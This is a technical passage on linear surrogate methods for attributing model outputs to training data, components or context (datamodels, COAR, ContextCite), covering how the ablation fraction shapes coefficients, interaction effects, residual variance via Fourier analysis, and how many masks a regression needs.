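Ilyas and colleagues call the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify a test image its *data support*. Misclassification here means that the average margin over retrained networks is below zero. They estimated the size of this set with a search guided by the datamodel:

1. Rank the training images by coefficient, from largest to smallest.
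2. For k = 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, train 20 networks without the top k images and average their margins on the test image.
3. Interpolate between these averages to find the k at which the margin reaches zero.
4. Add 20% to k as an allowance for noise.

For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the estimate was at most 250 training images, or 0.5% of the training set. For a fifth, it was below 40. The best alternative ranking needed more than 600 removals to reach the same fraction of test images.

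Networks retrained without the estimated sets misclassified 92% of the 300 test images on average over training runs. Before the extra 20% was added, the figure was 67%.

A successful check proves that the data support is no larger than the estimate, but the support could be much smaller. Step 3 finds k from retrained networks rather than from the sum of coefficients, so the check doesn't test the predicted size. Ilyas and colleagues also tried a version without retraining, which adds up the largest coefficients until the total exceeds the image's average margin. Its set sizes correlated strongly with those from the search.

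Choosing the features with the largest coefficients can miss the set whose removal has the largest effect, even when the surrogate predicts the effect of removing the chosen features exactly. Suppose an answer needs three sentences together, and its log-odds fall by 10 if any of them is missing. A fourth sentence independently adds 4. If each sentence is present with probability 1/2, the coefficients are 2.5 for each of the first three and 4 for the fourth. Deleting the sentence with the largest coefficient lowers the log-odds by 4, as predicted, but deleting any of the other three would lower them by 10.

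The same difficulty arises in ordinary linear regression, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove. They rank training points by their exact leave-one-out effects on a prediction, so estimation error plays no part. If the data contains c identical copies of a point, removing them all has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Here h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point affects its own fitted value. With two copies and h = 0.4, the ratio is 6 instead of 2. Two copies with modest individual effects can therefore matter more together than the two highest-ranked points. Effects can also cancel, so that removing the top two points changes the prediction less than removing one of them.

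No practical method is likely to find the best set to remove every time. Hu and colleagues point out that a closely related problem in linear regression is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The method in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) adds up the estimated effects of single examples to find a small set that changes a classifier's decision, but the search can fail. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) notes that sets found with datamodels aren't guaranteed to change the prediction, and that neither datamodels nor its own method guarantees the smallest set.

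Hu and colleagues found more influential sets by recalculating the scores after each removal than by using a single ranking, both in linear regression and in experiments with classifiers and neural networks. With ContextCite, this would require fitting a new regression for the shortened context at every step. Removing five sentences would take 160 forward passes at 32 masks per step, which is feasible. With datamodels, each step would require training another large collection of networks.

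## How the ablation fraction changes the answer

Removing 5% of the units in each mask can rank them differently from removing 50%, even when the prediction being explained, the units, the type of ablation and the output are the same. Running more masks won't make the rankings agree. A coefficient measures a unit's average effect alongside the other units that the masks leave in place. The ablation fraction determines how many other units remain, so it helps define what the coefficient measures as well as being a setting to tune.

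### Two pairs of units

Two units form an AND pair if the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, as when an answer combines two facts. They form an OR pair if each is a backup for the other, so the output is 1 when at least one is present and 0 otherwise, as when a document states a fact twice.

Let each mask remove each unit independently with probability a, the ablation fraction. Each unit's coefficient is then the mean output with the unit present minus the mean output with it absent. In the AND pair, the mean output with unit 1 present is 1 − a, the probability that unit 2 is also present. Without unit 1, the output is always 0, so each coefficient is 1 − a. In the OR pair, the output is always 1 with unit 1 present and has mean 1 − a without it, so each coefficient is a.

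The share of variance that the linear fit explains follows from these coefficients. Each mask entry has variance a(1 − a), and the entries are independent, so two coefficients of size w explain a variance of 2w²a(1 − a). An output that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1 − q). For the AND pair q is (1 − a)², and the explained share is

$$\frac{2(1-a)^2\cdot a(1-a)}{(1-a)^2\cdot a(2-a)}=\frac{2(1-a)}{2-a}.$$

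For the OR pair q is 1 − a², and the explained share is

$$\frac{2a^2\cdot a(1-a)}{a^2(1-a)(1+a)}=\frac{2a}{1+a}.$$

| Ablation fraction | AND: each coefficient | AND: variance explained | OR: each coefficient | OR: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 97% | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.9 | 95% |

Removing both units from the intact input changes the output by 1 in every row. For the OR pair, the coefficients predict a change of 0.1 at a = 0.05, 1 at a = 0.5 and 1.8 at a = 0.9. Only the coefficients at a = 0.5 correctly predict the effect of removing both units. Those at a = 0.05 are much better for removing one unit, because their values of 0.95 and 0.05 are close to the true effects of 1 and 0.

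The ablation fraction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third unit adds 0.3 to the output whatever else is present. It ranks far above both members of the OR pair at a = 0.05 and below both at a = 0.5, and the order changes at a = 0.3. If COAR ablates 5% of a network's filters, two filters that can each replace the other will look almost irrelevant. ContextCite deletes about half of the sentences, so two sentences that state the same fact will look important.

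A surrogate fitted at a low ablation fraction can miss a backup, and a test on fresh masks may not reveal the error. The unexplained variance for each pair is a²(1 − a)², which is 0.0625 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.002 at a = 0.05, where one mask in 400 removes both members of the OR pair. When other units also affect the output, the surrogate can therefore score well while almost completely missing the pair.

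### Large groups and small groups of training images

Ilyas and colleagues noticed that changing the ablation fraction changed which training images had the largest coefficients in a datamodel. They suggest that removing more of the data reveals larger groups of similar images, while removing less reveals a few decisive ones.

In one thought experiment, the test image shows a plane against a blue sky. If the training set has many similar pictures and each mask removes only a few of them, any network trained on the rest will recognise the plane. The output barely varies, so the regression gives each picture a coefficient close to zero, even if the pictures have a large effect together. When masks remove more of the data, some masks remove nearly all the similar pictures. The output then falls, and the regression divides the drop among those pictures.

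The opposite case is an unusual image that networks classify correctly because of just a few training images. When each mask removes a large share of the training images, the regression may spread the variation in the output over many of them. When each mask removes only a small share, the network usually classifies the unusual image correctly unless some of the decisive training images are missing, so the regression can identify them.

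Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a nearest-neighbour classifier in two dimensions, which labels a point according to the training points closest to it. As the share removed increases, the datamodel gives weight to a wider neighbourhood around the target. If the classifier copies the label of the closest remaining point, the fifth-closest point affects the label only when the four closer ones are all missing. This has probability a⁴, where a is the fraction of points removed, which is 0.004 at 25%, 0.06 at 50% and 0.66 at 90%. The point's coefficient is this probability times the difference between its own label and the average label that the classifier would copy if that point were missing too.

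A similar calculation makes the argument about groups more precise. Suppose a network classifies a test image correctly, with output 1, if at least t of M similar training images are present, and gets output 0 otherwise. Adding one of these images matters only when exactly t − 1 of the others remain, so its coefficient is

$$\binom{M-1}{t-1}(1-a)^{t-1}a^{M-t}.$$

Both pairs have M = 2, with t = 2 for the AND pair and t = 1 for the OR pair. The table gives each image's coefficient at the four fractions Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

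| Images required | 25% removed | 50% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Either of 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Any 11 of 21 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.002 | under 0.00001 |
| Any 3 of 20 | under 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The coefficient is largest when the share of images kept is (t − 1)/(M − 1), which leaves the group close to its threshold. The peak therefore depends on the share of the group that the network needs, not on the group's size. The hypothesis about large and small groups holds when typical images have many interchangeable neighbours and unusual ones depend on most of a small set. It fails for two images that can replace each other, because their coefficients grow as masks remove more data even though the group is very small.

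Heavy removal can identify a group but give the wrong size for its effect. In the last row, the 20 coefficients at 90% removal add up to 5.7, but removing all 20 images from the full training set lowers the output by only 1.

The evidence from real images fits the threshold calculation at least as well as the original hypothesis. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the datamodel fitted with 90% of the data removed gave large coefficients to a set of near-duplicates that the 50% datamodel missed. The threshold calculation predicts larger coefficients under heavy removal in this case, because near-duplicates can substitute for one another. Under the original hypothesis, light removal should find them, since Ilyas and colleagues elsewhere describe near-duplicates as a small, local group. For other test images, the 50% datamodel found similar images that the 90% one missed. All these examples were chosen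 as illustrations, so they don't establish how common either pattern is.

Datamodels fitted with less data removed also had fewer nonzero coefficients, which Ilyas and colleagues take as a sign that these datamodels depend on smaller groups. But they trained 1.5 million networks at 90% removal and only 300,000 at 50%, and LASSO can pick up more weak effects with more runs, so the difference may partly reflect the number of runs.

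### A simulation with overlapping groups

To isolate the effect of the ablation fraction, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear regression trained on 125 points. Each point had 150 binary features, and each feature was 1 for 10% to 50% of the points. The points sharing a feature formed a group, and the groups overlapped. Since there were more features than points, many regressions fitted the data exactly, and they used the one with the smallest coefficients.

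Datamodels were fitted to a million random subsets at each of several ablation fractions, enough to make sampling error negligible. Each group was then removed from the full training set, and the actual changes in the predictions were compared with those the datamodels predicted. For rare features, the correlation was highest when the datamodels came from lightly ablated data, and for common features, when they came from heavily ablated data.

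This is the clearest support for the hypothesis, since noise can't explain it, but the size of the remaining training set changes along with the size of the group. Removing the points with a common feature takes out up to half the training set, while removing those with a rare feature takes out about a tenth. Datamodels fitted to small training sets might predict the larger removals better just because those removals leave a small training set. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by removing rare and common groups from training sets of different sizes, so that the same number of points always remained.

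### When a group's effect far exceeds the sum

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022), Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues later studied theoretically how badly the sum of coefficients can mispredict the effect of removing a group of training examples at a given ablation fraction. In one example, the output equals 1 when more than half of a set of related training images are present. They argue that if masks remove less than half of the data, the effect of removing many of these images together can exceed the sum of their coefficients by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed.

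The table's row for 11 of 21 images is an example of this. At 25% removal, the 21 coefficients add up to 0.21, about a fifth of the true effect. For a set of 101 images under the same rule, the coefficients add up to about 0.000005. These figures confirm the exponential growth, but the factor printed in the paper's lemma is too large when the whole set is removed. For 21 images, that factor would be about 50,000.

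The problem depends partly on which output is recorded. Saunshi and colleagues also consider a smoother version, in which the probability of the correct label rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as more of the related images are present. Coefficients fitted to this probability vary with the ablation fraction. Converting the probability to log-odds makes it linear in the number of images, so the coefficients are the same at every fraction. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the effects of removing images add up so well when the output is a margin. The example has additive log-odds by construction, so it shows how much the choice of output can matter, but not that real networks behave this way.

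### Tests on components

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when a surrogate for a network's components is fitted at one ablation fraction and used at another. They fitted COAR twice to an ImageNet ResNet-50, once with 5% of the filters ablated and once with 10%, and tested both sets of coefficients over a range of fractions. The coefficients fitted at 5% predicted the outputs better when few filters were ablated, and those fitted at 10% did better when many were. The tests were the same for both sets, so the difference must come from the fraction used in the fit.

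Their other results vary only the test fraction. The figures are averages of correlations within one example.

| Model and task | Fraction in the fit | Correlation at each test fraction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 5% | 0.7 at 5%, 0.6 at 10% |
| GPT-2, simple stories | 2.5% | 0.89 at 1%, 0.85 at 2.5%, 0.83 at 5% |
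| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 2.5% | 0.66 at 1%, 0.66 at 2.5%, 0.58 at 5% |

The small decline on CIFAR-10, which Shah and colleagues describe as graceful, has two possible causes. The coefficients may be wrong for the heavier ablation, or the output may be less additive at that fraction, so that even coefficients fitted at 15% would score below 0.74.

The GPT-2 results suggest that the second cause matters. The correlation is higher at 1% than at 2.5%, where it would peak if only matching the fraction mattered. Lighter ablation is often an easier test because the number of missing units grows in proportion to a, while the number of pairs with both members missing grows with a². Single effects therefore tend to account for more of the variation at low fractions, unless most of the units that matter are backups for each other. Even at 1%, each mask removes about 645 of GPT-2's 64,512 components,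 which is still far from removing one at a time.

In some tests, the correlation peaked at the fitted fraction. When COAR used masks that ablated 5% of a CIFAR-10 network, its predictions for training images and corrupted test images were most accurate at 5%. Testing above or below the fitted fraction therefore has no consistent effect across models.

### Choosing a fraction

Ilyas and colleagues say they lack a precise theory of how the fraction affects a datamodel, even for simple models. They also question whether masks of one fixed size are the best choice, and suggest using earlier results to choose later masks.

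Saunshi and colleagues give exact formulas for the coefficients at any fraction, but the formulas don't determine which fraction to use. In principle, an output can behave very differently when masks keep 50% of the data than when they keep 60%. The researchers expect a trained network to change little when its training set grows by a fifth, but leave it to future work to express that stability mathematically. The average accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks is consistent with that expectation, rising only from 89.6% to 91.8% when the share of training data kept grows from 50% to 75%. Predictions for individual images could still change much more.

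The ablation fraction should match the surrogate's intended use. For predicting random ablations of 10% of the filters, the ResNet-50 results support fitting the surrogate at about 10%. Someone who will only delete one sentence at a time should measure leave-one-out effects, as far as the number of runs allows.

For deliberate removals, though, matching the ablation fraction to the overall share removed can be a mistake. The "chain-link fence" edit ablated only eight filters, and about 0.3% of random masks of that size would include any of them. Coefficients fitted at an ablation fraction of 5% were still enough to find them. Similarly, removing 200 images of one kind removes only 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but it may remove every image of that kind. Random masks that remove 0.4% almost never remove so much of one group, so they would not reveal any redundancy within it.

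The intended use may also be too broad for a single ablation fraction to match. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted at different fractions were best at predicting different deliberate removals, although correlations were strong at every fraction. They used datamodels fitted at 50% removal to predict removals from CIFAR-10, at 25% removal to do the same for satellite photographs, and at 80% removal to sort images into visually coherent clusters.

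Shah and colleagues checked how close the ablated models stayed to the originals by measuring the change in accuracy and the correlation between outputs before and after ablation. Ablating 1% of the components had little effect. Ablating 15% badly damaged the ResNets but not the vision transformer. Based on these checks, they used fractions of 5% and 10% in their main tests.

Checking how close the ablated network stays to the original takes little compute, because it needs no regression, and it prevents the coefficients from describing a network that no longer works. The check is better for setting an upper limit on the ablation fraction than for choosing a value below that limit. A network with many backups stays close to the original because the backups compensate for missing components, but at low fractions this compensation also gives those components small coefficients.

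The limit also depends on the type of ablation. Halving activations allows larger fractions than zeroing weights. Removing training data and retraining allows much larger fractions still, because each network adapts to the data that remains. The CIFAR-10 networks classified 81.6% of test images correctly with 80% of the training images removed, and 71.6% with 90% removed. On the satellite photographs, removing 80% of the training images cut accuracy from 33.8% to 14.7%.

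Shapley values avoid choosing a single fraction by giving every set size equal weight. Each member of a group of M interchangeable images gets 1/M whatever the threshold, so no group disappears. But because the values don't depend on the threshold, they also don't show whether removing one unit would change anything, as in the earlier examples with three units.

Weighting every mask size equally is also a choice about which ablated models count, because about 85% of the average then comes from masks that remove more than 15% of the units. For the ResNets, most of the average would come from badly damaged networks.

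In LIME for text, the user chooses the bandwidth ν instead of the ablation fraction. For a long text, the weighted average share of words removed is about 30% at the default bandwidth of 0.25, compared with 50% without weights. This average rises from about 14% at ν = 0.1 to more than 25% above ν = 0.2, which may help explain the change of sign that Mardaoui and Garreau found for the word "came".

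Comparing fits at several ablation fractions is the only one of these approaches that can distinguish the AND pair from the OR pair. As the masks remove more units, the coefficients of units that work together fall, and those of units that back each other up rise. With independent masks, the rate at which a unit's coefficient falls as the ablation fraction *a* increases equals the sum of its average pairwise interactions with all the other units.

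Opposite interactions can cancel in that sum. If a unit belongs to one AND pair and one OR pair, and the output adds the two, the unit's coefficient is (1 − a) + a = 1 at every fraction. A unit can therefore interact with others even if its coefficient is stable, though a real change in the coefficient does prove an interaction.

The main objection to comparing fractions is the extra computation, because each fraction needs its own runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained more than three million CIFAR-10 networks to cover four fractions. For a document or a trained network, a second fraction only doubles the number of forward passes. Rankings can also change because of sampling error, which depends on the fraction, or because LASSO shrinks the coefficients by different amounts. If the masks at each fraction are all the same size, the comparison should use rankings or gaps between coefficients,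 because the coefficients' overall level is arbitrary.

When ablation requires no retraining, it is usually worth the extra computation to fit a surrogate at each of two well-separated fractions, both below the level that breaks the model. If several units rise in the ranking at the higher fraction, they may be backups for one another. The experimenter can check by ablating them one at a time and then together.

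## Measuring how much a linear fit leaves out

The *residual variance* measures how much of the output a linear surrogate misses. It is the variance over random masks that remains after the best linear fit, and it limits the accuracy of any linear surrogate, however many masks the experimenter runs. If a unit's coefficient changes with the ablation fraction, the unit interacts with others, but the change doesn't measure the residual variance. Harmonic analysis, which splits functions into simple uncorrelated pieces, gives a formula for the residual variance and a way to estimate it without fitting a surrogate.

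### Single-unit, pair and higher terms

Code a kept unit as x_i = +1 and a removed one as x_i = −1, and suppose that masks keep each unit independently with probability 1/2. Every function of the mask then has exactly one expansion of the form

$$f=c_\emptyset+\sum_i c_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_{i<j<k}c_{ijk}x_ix_jx_k+\dots$$

This is its Fourier expansion, also called the Walsh expansion. It has one coefficient for each of the 2^n subsets of units, and the *degree* of a term is the number of units in it. Every term except the constant averages zero over the masks, and any two different terms are uncorrelated. Since each product of x's is +1 or −1, a non-constant term with coefficient c has variance c².

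The *weight* at degree k, written B_k, is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms of that degree. B₀ is the squared mean of the output, and the other weights add up to its variance.

A linear surrogate can represent only the constant and the degree-1 terms. The remaining terms are uncorrelated with these, so least squares recovers the constant and the degree-1 terms exactly, and the residual variance is B₂ + B₃ + … + B_n. The surrogate's coefficient for unit i is 2c_i, because x_i changes by 2 when the unit is removed.

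The earlier output that needs all three of its units is the product of the three factors (1 + x_i)/2, and every term in its expansion has a coefficient of 1/8. The output that needs just one of three units, no matter which, has almost the same expansion.

| Degree | Number of terms | Coefficient of each, all three needed | Coefficient of each, any one suffices | Weight in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
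| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/64 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 3/64 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The variance is 7/64 in both cases, and a linear fit explains 3/7 of it, or 43%. Because the weights are sums of squares, they measure how much of the variation comes from interactions, but not whether the units work only together or can replace each other.

For masks that keep units with some other probability p, the expansion replaces x_i with (z_i − p)/√(p(1 − p)), which also has mean 0 and variance 1. The weights change with p. When all three units are needed, a linear fit explains 43% of the variance at p = 0.5 but 90% at p = 0.9.

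### The error of any linear surrogate

Saunshi and colleagues used this expansion to work out, for any p, what a datamodel converges to as the number of training runs grows. Without a penalty, each coefficient converges to the unit's average effect on the output, which equals the unit's degree-1 Fourier coefficient divided by √(p(1 − p)). A ridge penalty multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor. A LASSO penalty of λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/(2p(1 − p)), and sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than that amount.

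Their proof also gives the error of a linear surrogate that isn't the best one. If w_i* are the best coefficients and w_i the ones in use, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f]-\mathbb{E}[g]\bigr)^2+p(1-p)\sum_i(w_i-w_i^*)^2+\sum_{k\ge2}B_k.$$

The first two terms come from errors in the intercept and coefficients, and the last is the residual variance. The formula assumes independent masks, so it is only approximate for datamodels and COAR, whose masks all have the same size.

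### Estimating the residual variance without a regression

The method runs the model on pairs of related masks. Draw the first mask as usual. For each unit, copy its entry into the second mask with probability r, and otherwise draw a new entry from the same distribution. The two entries for each unit then have correlation r. A degree-k term in the first mask is correlated only with the same term in the second, and each of its k units contributes a factor of r. The average product of the two outputs is therefore

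$$\mathbb{E}[f(z)f(z')]=B_0+rB_1+r^2B_2+r^3B_3+\dots$$

Mathematicians call this quantity the *noise stability* of f. It stays high when the mask changes slightly if most of the weight is at low degrees. *A survey on dynamical percolation* (2009) uses the same identity to study how random networks of open and closed connections respond when some connections change.

The left-hand side requires only model outputs, so Saunshi and colleagues estimate the residual variance as follows:

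1. Choose a few small values of r, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2.
2. For each value, run the model on many pairs of masks and average the products of their outputs.
3. Fit a quadratic in r to these averages, with no negative coefficients. Its constant estimates B₀ and its linear coefficient estimates B₁.
4. Estimate the average squared output, which is the noise stability at r = 1, and subtract B₀ and B₁.

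For the output that needs all three units, the noise stability is (1 + r)³/64. A quadratic through its values at r = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 gives B₁ = 2.98/64, so the estimated residual variance is 4.02/64, compared with the true value of 4/64. The small error comes from the degree-3 term, which a quadratic can't represent.

A larger r reduces the sampling error in B₁, because B₁ is a slope and the error in the averages is divided by r. But the terms that the quadratic omits also distort the slope, and this distortion grows with r². To estimate the residual variance of a bounded output to within ε, Saunshi and colleagues set r to about √ε and need on the order of 1/ε³ runs, whatever the number of units. Testing a fitted surrogate instead can take on the order of n/ε² runs, or fewer if most coefficients are zero. The method should therefore save the most runs for training sets and large networks,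 since fitting a surrogate for a document of 98 sentences takes little compute anyway.

### What the CIFAR-10 experiment measured

Saunshi and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each network trained on 5,000 of them and classified about 71% of test images correctly. For each of r = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, they drew 600 pairs of training sets and trained ten networks on each set, for a total of 12,000 networks per value of r. They recorded the correct-class margins of 1,000 test images.

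For almost half of the test images, the estimated residual variance was less than a tenth of the average squared margin. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that a good linear fit exists for most images. The fit was best for images that the networks classified confidently, rightly or wrongly, and much worse for images with margins near zero.

Both findings depend on the denominator, the average squared margin, which includes the squared mean, B₀. Any surrogate can match B₀ with its intercept alone. Suppose an output has a variance of 1, half of which comes from interactions. The ratio that Saunshi and colleagues report is 0.5 if the mean margin is 0, but 0.5/26, about 0.02, if the mean margin is 5. The surrogate would explain half the variance in both cases. At least part of the link with confidence could therefore come from the division. The same runs could show whether it does, because subtracting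 B₀ from the denominator gives the share of the variance that a linear fit misses.

Their explanation for why linear surrogates work has a similar weakness. They expect two networks trained on overlapping data to behave alike, and they prove that the residual variance is at most (1 − h)/(1 − r²) times the average squared output. Here h is the noise stability divided by that average. About 44% of the test images had h above 0.9. But when r is at most 0.2, h can exceed 0.9 only if the squared mean is more than seven times the variance. A high h in that range therefore shows mainly that the margin varies little compared with its average, and this can also be true of an output whose variation comes entirely from interactions.

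The estimates for individual images were also noisy. Those from r = 0.05 and 0.1 had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with those from r = 0.1 and 0.2. Including the value at r = 1 in the polynomial fit made the results more robust, although the proof doesn't use it. Subtracting the mean output before multiplying would probably help too, and it changes only B₀. If the outputs have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, subtraction reduces the standard error of the average of 600 products from about 0.29 to 0.04. Dividing by r = 0.1 still turns that 0.04 into 0.4, which is large for a weight that can't exceed 1.

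### Interactions in language models

More recent work on language models has examined which interactions matter most. *SPEX* (2025) applies the Fourier expansion to a model's output as words, documents or image patches are masked. It describes these outputs as sparse (most coefficients are close to zero) and of low degree (the large coefficients involve few units). *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds that important interactions among many units usually come with important interactions among smaller subsets of those units. If this pattern extends to single units, a linear surrogate will often identify the units involved in an interaction, even though it predicts their joint effect badly.

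However, a sparse function can still be nonlinear. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced a language model's output on every possible mask. With ten units, 3% of the 1,024 subsets is about 30 terms, while a linear surrogate has ten coefficients and an intercept. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which a few interactions suffice, including that the average output rises as the masks reveal more of the input. Both papers define interactions differently from the Fourier expansion, so their percentages are not shares of variance. A later section covers surrogates that include interaction terms.

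### Why training noise requires independent runs

When each run trains a network, the recorded output is f(z) plus noise from the random initialisation and data order. If the two networks in a pair train independently, their noise is unrelated and cancels from the average product. One run per mask is then enough in principle, although more runs make the average more precise.

The exception is r = 1, where both masks are the same. Squaring one network's output adds the noise variance to the estimate of the average squared output, and all of it ends up in the estimated residual variance. To avoid this, the experimenter can train two networks with different random seeds on the same subset and multiply their outputs.

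Averaging over several networks before squaring only reduces the problem. Suppose the choice of subset causes a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from interactions, and the training noise has a variance of 4. Averaging over ten networks leaves a noise variance of 0.4, which raises the estimated residual variance from 0.1 to 0.5 and the estimated total variance from 1 to 1.4. The surrogate would then appear to miss about 36% of the variance when it really misses 10%.

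Another approach is to fix the random seed, as *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) does in its analysis. The mask then determines the output, but the noise may remain. If leaving out different images scatters the outputs as much as changing the seed would, the scatter has no simple pattern across masks, and almost all of it falls at degree 2 or higher, where it counts as interaction. Ilyas and Engstrom's accurate predictions with a fixed seed show that this doesn't always happen, at least when only 1% of the data is missing.

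### Three sources of error

Ilyas and colleagues give two reasons why a datamodel's predictions may differ from the true average outputs. They may have trained too few networks to find the best linear function, and the best function may not be linear. When the test uses single networks rather than averages, training noise is a third source of error. The expected squared error on fresh masks is the sum of the three contributions, and each is reduced in a different way.

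| Source | Contribution to the squared error | What reduces it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | B₂ + B₃ + … + B_n | A different output, mask distribution or type of surrogate | Noise stability |
| Training noise | Variance between runs with the same mask | Averaging the test outputs over several runs | Retraining on the same subset |
| Too few masks | Errors in the intercept and coefficients | More masks, or a better choice of penalty | Subtracting the other two from the total |

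For example, suppose a datamodel has a squared error of 1.30 on single networks, retraining on the same subsets gives a noise variance of 0.80, and the estimated residual variance is 0.15. The remaining 0.35 comes from inaccurate coefficients. Training more networks for the regression could reduce the error to 0.95 at best.

COAR has no training noise, so running the network on pairs of related masks would help separate the other two sources. Each pair requires only two forward passes per image.

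Separating the sources of error matters most when someone else has calculated the coefficients. Karchmer and colleagues consider a company that pays people for their training data in proportion to their coefficients. The company could save half the money by halving every coefficient. An outsider who tests the published coefficients on new subsets might find a squared error of 0.22, but wouldn't know whether the best linear surrogate also has an error of 0.22 or only 0.022. The outsider can find out by comparing the measured error with an estimate of the residual variance, without repeating the full regression.

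In their protocol, the company trains the networks needed for that estimate, and the outsider retrains a random sample of them to catch cheating. The outsider then needs on the order of 1/ε² training runs instead of 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted difference between the two errors.

Passing this check doesn't guarantee that any one person's coefficient is accurate. At p = 1/2, an excess error of 0.01 allows one coefficient to be wrong by 0.2, or 200 coefficients to be wrong by 0.014 each. If those 200 are all too high, the prediction for removing the whole group is off by 2.8, even though the excess error averaged over random masks is still only 0.01.

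### When the effects of a group add up

Saunshi and colleagues also calculated the average effect of deleting a group I from a random training set. It is p times the sum of the group's coefficients, minus

$$\sum_{J\subseteq I,\;|J|\ge2}(-1)^{|J|}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{|J|/2}c_J.$$

The factor p appears because each member was in the random set only with probability p. The correction contains only interactions within the group, since those involving outside units average out. The effects are therefore additive if the members don't interact with one another, or if their interactions cancel.

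The two outputs with three units have the same weights, so comparing them shows how much the signs matter. At p = 1/2, the coefficients for both outputs predict that deleting all three units from a random mask lowers the output by 3/8 on average. The actual average drop is 1/8 when all three units are needed and 7/8 when any one suffices.

A small residual variance does not guarantee a small correction for a large group. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the correction is smaller than √(residual variance) / (1 − p)^(|I|/2). At p = 1/2, a residual variance of 0.0001 still permits a correction of up to about 10 for a group of 20 images. They point out that the effects Ilyas and colleagues measured grew roughly in proportion to the number of images removed, or more slowly. Real corrections therefore seem to be far below this limit, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

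It also concerns deletions from a random subset. When the group is deleted from the full training set instead, the errors come from different interactions. At p = 1/2, as explained earlier, only pairs with exactly one member in the group contribute to the error.

### What a low residual variance can conceal

Interactions can contribute to the single-unit coefficients, so a linear fit can explain much of their effect. For example, if masks remove each unit independently with 10% probability, a linear fit explains 90% of the variance of an output that needs three units to all be present. The residual variance measures only what the linear fit misses under one mask distribution, and it can greatly understate the interactions in the model.

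The residual variance is also little affected by errors on removals that few masks contain, such as deleting every copy of a repeated fact. Suppose a document states a fact three times, and the output falls by 1 only if all three mentions are missing. Removing a separate sentence also lowers the output by 1. With 10% of the sentences removed at random, a linear surrogate explains 99% of the variance, but it predicts a drop of 0.03 for deleting all three mentions, when the true drop is 1.

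An average over many examples can also hide those with a poor fit. If surrogates explain 95% of the variance for 90 images and 10% for the other ten, the average is 86.5%. If the fit is worse near the decision boundary, as Saunshi and colleagues report, surrogates are least reliable for the predictions that a small removal is most likely to change. A histogram of the share explained for each image would show the poor fits, provided that the denominator is the variance.

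## How many masks the regression needs

The residual variance also determines how many masks an accurate regression needs. Each mask removes many units at once, so the regression has to separate each unit's effect from everything else that changed the output. It can account for the additive effects of the other units, but any variation that a linear fit can't represent acts as noise on every coefficient.

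### The error of one coefficient

Suppose m masks remove each of n units independently with probability a. The output is

$$f(z)=b^*+w_1^*z_1+\dots+w_n^*z_n+r(z),$$

where the starred values belong to the best linear surrogate and r(z) is what it misses, with mean 0 and variance v. If each run trains a network, r(z) includes the training noise.

Imagine that we already knew every coefficient except the one for unit i. We could subtract the other terms from each output and compare the average over the runs that keep unit i, about m(1 − a) of them, with the average over the ma runs that remove it. The variance of that difference is

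$$\frac{v}{m(1-a)}+\frac{v}{ma}=\frac{v}{m\,a(1-a)}.$$

In practice the regression has to estimate the other coefficients from the same runs, which uses up about one run per unit. Replacing m with m − n − 1 allows for this. The correction hardly matters with 50 masks per unit, but with only two masks per unit it doubles the variance.

Errors in the coefficients add a(1 − a) times the sum of their squares to the squared error on fresh masks, as the previous section explained. Summing over n coefficients cancels the factor a(1 − a) and leaves

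$$\text{added error}\approx\frac{v\,n}{m-n-1}.$$

With c masks per unit and many units, this is about v/(c − 1).

| Masks per unit | Added error | Total error on fresh masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10v | 11v |
| 2 | v | 2v |
| 5 | 0.25v | 1.25v |
| 10 | 0.11v | 1.11v |
| 20 | 0.05v | 1.05v |

Ordinary least squares therefore needs a number of masks proportional to the number of units. It performs worst when the two numbers are almost equal, because it can then only just fit r(z) in every run, and this fit distorts the coefficients. Beyond ten or twenty masks per unit, more masks barely help, since the error can't fall below v.

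The formula assumes that the size of r(z) doesn't depend on which units are present. When masks remove few units, this assumption can fail badly, and the formula then gives far too small a standard error for units that interact. For example, in the OR pair, where either unit can replace the other, each unit has a coefficient of 0.05 at a = 0.05. With 1,000 masks, the formula gives a standard error of 0.007, but the true value is about 0.03, because only two or three of the masks remove both units and the estimated coefficients depend on exactly how many do.

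### Noise from interactions and noise from training

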